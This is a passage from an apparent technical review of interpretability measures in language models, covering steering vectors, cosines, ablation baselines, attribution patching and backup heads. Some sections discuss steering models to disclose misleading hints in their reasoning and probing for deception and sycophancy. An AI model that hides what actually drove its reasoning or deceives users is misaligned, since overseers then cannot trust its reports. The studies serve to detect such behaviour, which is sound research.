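Steering can also raise the margin without improving the answers. On 1,024 new examples, the same method raised Qwen's margin by 0.37, but accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models tested. In another experiment, steering usually helped when the user was wrong and hurt when the user was right, which suggests that it made the model more likely to disagree with the user in general.

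### Vectors that agree but barely steer

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models mention misleading hints, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, in their written reasoning. One type of steering vector was the difference between the average state for reasoning that mentioned the hint and the average state for reasoning that did not. In the main experiments, the vector added to the model's state always had length 5.

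For Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from three datasets and from all of them combined had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, far above chance. But steering had almost no effect on two of the datasets. On the third, GPQA, it raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by five percentage points, because 15% of answers gained a mention and 10% lost one.

These cosines show that different datasets give similar vectors, but they give no information about the gradient. The vectors might share a component that records whether the reasoning has mentioned the hint but doesn't make a mention more likely.

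The steering may also have been too weak. The vectors came from layers 3, 9 and 16, and adding a vector of fixed length has less effect where the hidden states are longer. In this model, adding a vector of length 7.5 raised mentions of the hint by about four points on average across four kinds of hint, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

Gemma-3 12B gave the opposite result. A vector from one dataset, BBH, had cosines of at most 0.17 with the vectors from the others, but it still increased mentions on MMLU. Nguyen and colleagues also used two optimisation methods to find vectors. These vectors were almost orthogonal to the difference-of-means vectors, with cosines of at most 0.04, and worked about as well. But the cosines are from GPQA, where the main vector's effect was 6 points with a 90% interval of plus or minus 9, so similar effects there are weak evidence that the vectors work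 equally well. On MMLU, where steering worked best, all four methods raised mentions by 24 to 28 points.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a vector's effect depended mainly on the dataset they tested it on. Across models and datasets, the effect of a vector from another dataset had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, and 0.22 with the same vector's effect on the dataset it came from. Part of the 0.97 arises because both effects were measured on the same test questions, but the correlation was still 0.75 when each effect was measured on a different half of the questions. In the formula, changing the test dataset changes the gradient but not the vector or its length.

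These effects don't follow the linear formula closely. On MMLU, the effect stayed at 26 to 28 points as the length of the push tripled from 2.5 to 7.5. The share of answers that mentioned the hint may have been close to its maximum, since it had risen from 62% to 89% at length 5. Testing random vectors of the same lengths would show how much of the change depends on direction.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produce code

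Researchers have also found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each make the same model write code. Every pair has a cosine of zero, so two steering vectors can produce the same behaviour without having a high cosine.

The 800 orthogonal vectors can't each have a cosine of about 0.3 with a single direction for code, as one early explanation proposed. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so at most 11 of the vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction. If all 800 have the same cosine with it, that cosine is at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035, about twice the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

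Length could make up for such a small cosine. The original code vector worked at norm 7, but the orthogonal ones had norm 20 and stopped working when shortened to 7. A vector of norm 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a projection of 0.7, the same as a vector of norm 7 with a cosine of 0.1.

Averages of the orthogonal vectors mostly failed to make the model write code. Averaging n orthogonal vectors of norm 20 gives a vector of norm 20/√n, or about 7 for eight vectors, so the averages may have been too short. Multiplying them by √n made the model write code again.

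This result is also evidence against the idea that there is a single code direction and that the model responds linearly to pushes along it. If eight vectors each have a projection of 0.7 along that direction, their average also has a projection of 0.7, so the average should have worked without rescaling. Either the total length of the push matters, or the vectors act along different directions and each needs a large push. In both cases, pushes of norm 20 are too large for the linear formula to apply. For small pushes, any vector that makes code more likely must have a positive dot product with the gradient.

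### The same vector with opposite effects

*Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) shows that a vector's effect can change sign between prompts. Each prompt gave the colours of two people, as in "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and asked about one of them. Shu found a direction that represents whether the two colours match, and measured how an edit along it changed the margin for the colour of the person asked about.

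In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same edit at the same dose raised this margin by 0.0030 in one set of prompts and lowered it by 0.0022 in another set with different wording and answer colours. Both effects were small, but their 95% intervals excluded zero. Because the edit vector was the same in both sets (cosine 1), the difference must come from how the edit affects later layers and the new answer pair. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was positive in both sets.

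Nonlinearity is an unlikely explanation, at least for small pushes. In a separate test with other directions, Shu made the push 2.5 times larger. The response kept almost the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.9995, and its length grew by the expected factor to within 0.1%.

Alignment can also change as an intervention passes through the model. Shu estimated the input change that corresponded to a change in a hidden feature, then added part of the estimate to the real input. Source alignment is the cosine between the estimated and actual input changes, and response alignment is the cosine between the changes they cause in later states. In Llama-3.2-1B, updating the estimate to use information from both versions of the input improved source alignment, but response alignment on the colour prompts fell from 0.18 to 0.05.

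Suppose the true change is (1, 0, 0), and later layers leave the first entry unchanged, multiply the second by ten and set the third to zero. The estimate (1, 0, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the true change, but it produces the correct response, (1, 0, 0), so the cosine between the responses is 1. The estimate (1, 0.5, 0) has a higher cosine with the true change, 0.89, but it produces the response (1, 5, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.20 with the correct response.

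A response can also have the right direction and the wrong length, which Shu calls its amplitude. If a is the length of a predicted response divided by the length of the real one, and c is here the cosine between them, the squared error relative to the real response is

$$E=1+a^2-2ac .$$

At a cosine of 0.8, the error is 0.36 when a = 0.8 but 1.8 when a = 2, which is worse than predicting no response.

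Shu compared two ways of predicting responses to grammar prompts in Llama-3.2-1B. One predictor used only similar examples, and the other used all of them. The first had a cosine 0.023 higher, but its error was also 0.040 higher because its predictions were too long. After fitting one scale factor for each predictor, the difference in error was −0.002, with an interval that included zero.

### Steering a choice between pain and pleasure

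In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) compared how easily a concept can be read from a model with how strongly it can steer the model. They had Gemma-2-9B-it choose 1, 2 or 3 to win that many points. Some prompts attached pain to choosing 3, and others attached pleasure to choosing 2. They defined the margin as the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", and examined the first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

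A probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first two layers on. This is weak evidence of a special representation of valence. The templates allow only 36 different prompts, and a linear probe can separate almost any 36 points in thousands of dimensions, however they are labelled. Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts. Each prompt contained the word "pain" or "pleasure", so a classifier that counts words should have been perfect too, and its reported AUROC of 0.74 is hard to explain.

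They then steered along the difference between the average states for pleasure and pain, with pushes of up to 200 in either direction.

| Direction and site | Change in margin at +200 | Change in margin at −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, state after layer 10 | +0.13 | −1.50 |
| Valence, state after layer 13 | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| Valence, state after layer 14 | +1.19 | −1.03 |
| Valence, state after layer 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 |
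| Unembedding of "2" minus "3", state after layer 15 | +49.81 | −59.19 |

Steering the output of the attention block in layer 14 produced the largest valence effects, raising the margin by up to 2.00 and lowering it by up to 2.19. Layer 14 is late among the layers examined, but only a third of the way through the model. The comparison starts at layer 10, so it doesn't show whether steering the earliest layers, where the probe already worked, would have had less effect.

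Steering along the unembedding difference was a control. A vector added at layer 15 remains in the running sum, so adding one along this difference should raise the margin directly. The large effect confirms that the steering code worked. It can also be compared with the valence effect, because both vectors had the same length and were added at the same site.

Steering with the valence direction at layer 15 has a much smaller effect on the margin than steering with the unembedding difference. Half the difference between the effects at +200 and −200 is 1.25 for valence and 54.5 for the unembedding difference, a ratio of 0.023. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.017 with the unembedding difference. A random steering vector of length 200 could therefore have an effect similar to that of valence through the direct path alone. The reversed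 signs at layer 13 add to the concern that the effect isn't specific to valence. Steering with random vectors would help settle this.

Correlation gave a very different impression of alignment. Across prompts, the correlation between the state's projection on the valence direction and one of the digit logits reached 0.985. Anything that differs between the pain and pleasure prompts can correlate with the logits this way, even if the model doesn't use it to make the choice.

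Bianco and Shiller also report that the valence effect was flat for pushes of up to 2, and infer that it appears mainly with large pushes. But all reported margins are multiples of 1/32, or about 0.03. If the effect grew in proportion to the push up to +200, a push of 2 would change the margin by about 0.01, too small to register.

### Imposed size and natural size

Steering tests what a direction does at a length that the experimenter chooses. In normal use, the direction contributes according to its natural coefficient. If the response is linear and a push of length c changes the margin by ΔM, a natural component of length a contributes

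$$\frac{a}{c}\,\Delta M .$$

A direction that adds 2 to the margin at length 200 adds only 0.1 at a natural length of 10. A large steering effect can therefore come from a direction that normally contributes little, as with the valence direction in the maze experiment of Li, Chen and colleagues. This calculation fails if the push is so large that the margin no longer changes in proportion to it. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, for example, stronger steering at the highest cosine reduced the gain in the target concept.

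Bianco and Shiller tested the valence direction at its natural size in two ways at layer 15. Removing the state's component along the direction lowered the margin from 1.25 to 1.125. Replacing the last token's entire state with the average state for either pleasure prompts or pain prompts left the margin at 1.25, so the natural difference between the two averages had no measurable effect there, although a push of 200 along the same direction raised the margin by 0.94. Later layers could still have used the words "pain" and "pleasure" from earlier tokens, which the replacement left unchanged.

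## Measuring contribution across many prompts

A feature's natural coefficient changes from prompt to prompt, so its effect on one prompt may be unusual. Researchers therefore often measure effects over a whole dataset and report which features are important. "Important" can refer to at least four quantities.

### Four measures of importance

Let a be a feature's coefficient on one prompt and M the margin.

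- **Sensitivity** is the change in the margin per unit of the coefficient, s = ∂M/∂a.
- **Contribution** is the sensitivity times the coefficient, c = s × a.
- **Share of variation** is the covariance of the contribution with the margin across prompts, divided by the variance of the margin. It measures how much of the difference between prompts comes from the feature.
- **Removal effect** is the change in the margin when a researcher takes the feature out and lets the rest of the model run.

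If the contributions of all features add up to the margin, their shares of variation add up to 1:

$$\sum_i\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_i,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}=1 .$$

A single share can be negative, if the feature pushes the margin down on the prompts where the margin is high.

The cosine between a feature and the decision direction measures sensitivity at best, because the other three quantities also depend on the coefficient. That is probably why removing the most sensitive features flipped few answers in Tiwari and colleagues' truth-probe study.

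### An example with four prompts

Suppose that two features, A and B, produce the whole margin on four prompts.

| Prompt | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Margin | Margin without A | Margin without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A supplies the whole average margin. Its contribution is the same on every prompt, so its covariance with the margin and its share of the variation are both 0. B adds nothing to the average, but its covariance with the margin is 5, which equals the margin's variance, so its share is 1. A explains why the model favours the first answer overall, and B explains why it favours that answer on prompt 4 but not on prompt 1.

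Removing either A or B flips one answer and changes the margin by 2 on average, ignoring signs. A paper that reported only those figures would make the two features look equally important.

The cosines don't distinguish A from B either. If the decision direction and both feature directions have length 1, A could have a cosine of 0.1 and a coefficient of 20 on every prompt, while B has a cosine of 0.5 and coefficients of −6, −2, 2 and 6. Alternatively, A could have a cosine of 0.5 and a coefficient of 4 on every prompt, while B has a cosine of 0.1 and coefficients of −30, −10, 10 and 30. Every number in the table is the same in both cases.

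Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measured variation by intervention. They replaced a component's output on one prompt with its output on another, averaged the squared change in the margin, and divided by twice the margin's variance. With a replacement drawn at random from the four prompts, this swap index is 0 for A and 1 for B, the same as their shares. Setting the output to zero instead gives 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. If effects are linear, the swap index minus the zero index is

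$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)-\bar c^{\,2}}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(M)},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average contribution. The difference is positive for features like B and negative for features like A.

For factual completions in GPT-2 small, Guo and colleagues' method ranked the first feedforward block first among 24 attention and feedforward blocks. Zeroing ranked it 9th, direct logit attribution 11th and a gradient method 13th. The block's swap index was 2.31 times its zero index, and they infer that the block carries content specific to the prompt. With random replacements, any linear component with an average contribution of zero would have a ratio of 2, so most of the difference between the two indices needs no special explanation. But they took replacements from prompts with similar margins, which tends to make the effects of swaps smaller, so a ratio above 2 may still be notable.

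### Removal to zero and removal to the mean

A researcher who removes a feature has to replace it with some value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from the average. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only the deviation. In the example, setting A to its average changes nothing, because A never deviates from it. For B, whose average is zero, the two methods give the same result.

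*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. How much this matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical rules, replacing their activations either with zeros or with averages. The drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in most models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were close to zero in the models with high correlations and often far from zero in GPT-2. The two methods also agreed fairly well for five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) links to mathematics. The drop on a set of school mathematics problems was 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with averages.

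On a single prompt, either replacement can do something other than remove the neuron's contribution. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the same statement made false. The midpoint, 2, favours neither answer. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement puts it 2 below the midpoint, while the false statement puts it only 1 below. Later layers therefore receive a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one the false statement produces.

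Replacing an activation with its average over a dataset has a similar problem. If the average is 2.5, and the activations for another pair of statements are 2.1 and 1.9, the replacement is five times as far from that pair's midpoint as either natural value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports these distances for the neurons with the largest effect on True/False answers in four models. Replacement by the average reached 5.1 times the natural distance. Setting a feature to the midpoint of each pair avoids the problem but requires matched pairs of prompts.

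### Gradients that hold only locally

Removing thousands of components one at a time takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate each component's effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in that component. This is called attribution patching when the change comes from another prompt. Like the gradient, the estimate is reliable only for small changes. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), raising an input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so an estimate using that slope would be far too small.

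In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared gradient estimates with the effects of real replacements for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. On sentences where GPT-2 has to name the right one of two people, head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect, but the gradient estimates understated it by a factor of 4.4 and placed it 27th.

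The standard remedy adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the way. If δ is the change in the component and H the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

$$\Delta M\approx g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the error on the naming task from 20% to 8%, and splitting the change into five steps lowered it to 4%. In Pythia-410M, a single step was too long for the correction and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps lowered it to 18%.

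On factual questions, the estimates were still off by 32 to 64% with five steps. Adding up gradients along the path should give the exact effect if the steps are small enough. But ten steps still left an error of 64% in Pythia-410M, so either the path needs many more steps or something else causes the error.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to flag estimates that need checking. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

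*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures some effects exactly and uses them to predict the errors in the remaining estimates. According to the paper, accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee the right result for a group of components changed together.

### Features that cancel or stand in for one another

If one feature contributes 8 to the margin and another contributes −7, together they add 1. Removing only the first lowers the margin by 8, but removing both lowers it by 1.

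Cancellation on this scale is common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, calculated the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. The number of components that seem to matter therefore depends on whether contributions are divided by the sum of their absolute values or by the net. Dividing by the sum of absolute values, a prediction depends on thousands of components or more, whereas 53 components supplied 90% of the net for a prediction in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture.

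The smaller count assumes that most of the remaining contributions cancel out, and this needs to be tested by experiment. When Oskin kept eight components at the position of the prediction and set all others there to zero, the model still predicted the same token. When the eight components were chosen at random, this never happened in 115 predictions.

Features can also substitute for one another. Suppose a model adds 3 to the margin whenever at least one of two features is present. When both are present, removing only one leaves the margin unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 3.

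*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied such backups in GPT-2 small on the same naming task. Removing three heads that help write the correct name changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing those three together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Gong, Lu and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component, in which case no score built from those measurements can distinguish the two.

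One way to find backup heads is to remove the main heads first and see which other heads then have a larger effect when removed. This method identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. It requires knowing the main heads in advance.

### Later layers that compensate

A later layer can offset part of a feature's effect without reacting to its removal. Suppose a feature adds 5 to the margin directly, and a later neuron responds to the feature by subtracting 2. Removing the feature removes both effects, so the margin falls by 3. The drop is less than 5 because the neuron stops subtracting, although it looks as if the model has compensated for the removal.

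Ahmad and colleagues found that this explains much of the apparent repair in their four models. They changed the activations of one or two neurons that carried about half of the True/False signal, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed almost linearly with the signal, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Direct logit attribution would give 5 for the feature in the example, but a gradient through the later layers gives the correct total of 3 because the response is linear.

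The same example shows that Gong and colleagues' figure of 1.9 doesn't by itself prove that the backups were dormant. Removing the feature lowers the margin by 3, removing the neuron raises it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3. The joint drop of 3 is larger than the sum of the separate effects, a drop of 1, although nothing was dormant. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same GPT-2 circuit, and seven followed the straight-line pattern, all in opposition to the signal. Their results don't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

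*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives similar evidence from Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads one by one, heads that suppress copied tokens gradually stopped suppressing them, and backup heads responded more strongly.

Direct logit attribution can be a poor predictor of what happens when a component is removed, because the component may also affect the output through other components. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, compared attribution with the effect of removal in 41 models that judge which of two answers is better. The correlation across components was only 0.31. Attribution peaked at layer 30, but removal had its largest effect at layer 18. About 82% of the effect the paper traced for the models' biases passed through other components.

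### Reading a reported cosine

Suppose a paper reports that "the concept direction has cosine 0.4 with the decision direction". To judge how much the concept affects the model's answers, a reader also needs a baseline, the norms, the typical coefficient, information about centring, the size of the contribution relative to the margin, and an ablation with matched controls.

In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.4 is about 26 times the typical value for two random directions, but vectors from the same model make a better baseline than random ones. Ahmad and colleagues took the cosine between an earlier neuron's output and a later direction's input weights, and compared it with the cosines for the input weights of 2,000 randomly chosen directions in the same layer. The resulting score ranked the later directions by how strongly they responded, with a rank correlation of 0.73. It did not give the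 size or sign of the response, so it could not distinguish directions that pass on a signal from those that oppose it.

A concept's contribution to the margin is the cosine multiplied by the two norms and the coefficient. Suppose the decision direction has norm 2 and the concept direction has norm 1. With the reported cosine of 0.4, each unit of the coefficient then adds 0.8 to the margin. Suppose also that the margins average 8, with a standard deviation of 4. All three rows below are compatible with that cosine.

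| Average coefficient | Standard deviation of coefficient | Average contribution | Largest possible share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 10% |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is the standard deviation of the contribution divided by the standard deviation of the margin. This ratio is an upper limit on the share of the margin's variation that the concept can explain. The concept hardly matters in the first row, accounts for the whole average margin in the second, and could explain all of the margin's variation between prompts in the third.

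Interpreting a coefficient requires knowing its unit. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared probe directions of different lengths by rescaling each one so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average state without a behaviour to the average state with it. This makes the strengths of different directions comparable and relates them to differences that occur naturally in the model.

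Centring the coefficients would remove the second row's average contribution of 8 and leave typical deviations of 0.4, making the row look unimportant. A paper should therefore report averages and deviations separately. If its "decision direction" is one answer's unembedding rather than the difference between two answers' unembeddings, the cosine may include a part that raises both answers' logits equally.

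A contribution of 0.4 could decide the answer when the margin is 0.3, but not when it is 8. Hu and colleagues used this comparison to predict when rewriting a question would make Qwen3-32B answer incorrectly. They used a gradient to predict how much each rewrite would reduce the margin, then divided that drop by the original margin, so a value above 1 should mean a flipped answer. At the middle of the model, almost no rewrite reached 1, although 193 of 2,394 caused a failure. A contribution therefore still needs to be tested by intervention, even when it is measured relative to the margin.

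In an ablation, the control should match the feature in everything except the property being tested. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) removed features whose output vectors promote groups of related tokens in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a control feature of matched norm that was active at the same position but promoted no such group. They measured how much each removal changed the logit of the main token promoted by the original feature. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the layers tested when they removed the original feature, and from 0.02 to 0.13 when they removed the control.

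This is good evidence that alignment affects the output when length doesn't differ. But each tested feature was measured on the prompt that activated it most, so the typical effect is probably smaller. If the controls had lower coefficients on those prompts, that would also explain part of the gap.

Random controls are weaker but still useful. Mukherjee and Sitaram reduced their models' preference for answers in a particular position by 33 to 54% by removing the heads they had identified, and by about 3% by removing random heads. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. They removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth, and this didn't reveal the backups, so the effect was specific to the heads they had originally removed rather than a result of general damage.

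### When the cosine is enough

Cosine is the right measure of whether two methods have found the same direction, because vector length often depends on the method. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, derived directions for the same behaviours by logistic regression and by difference of means. The cosine between two such directions could measure how closely they agree, but not which one steers better. In their tests, difference of means steered better for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, while logistic regression steered better for sycophancy.

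The same applies to the two vectors of a sparse autoencoder feature, one that detects the feature in a state and one that writes it back. Liu and Deng used the cosine between the two to check whether reading and writing happen along the same direction. In Gemma-2, the two vectors align closely and the model uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so, as expected, analysing what features detect and what they promote gave similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate vectors for input and output tokens, early-layer features mostly matched input tokens and late-layer features mostly matched output tokens.
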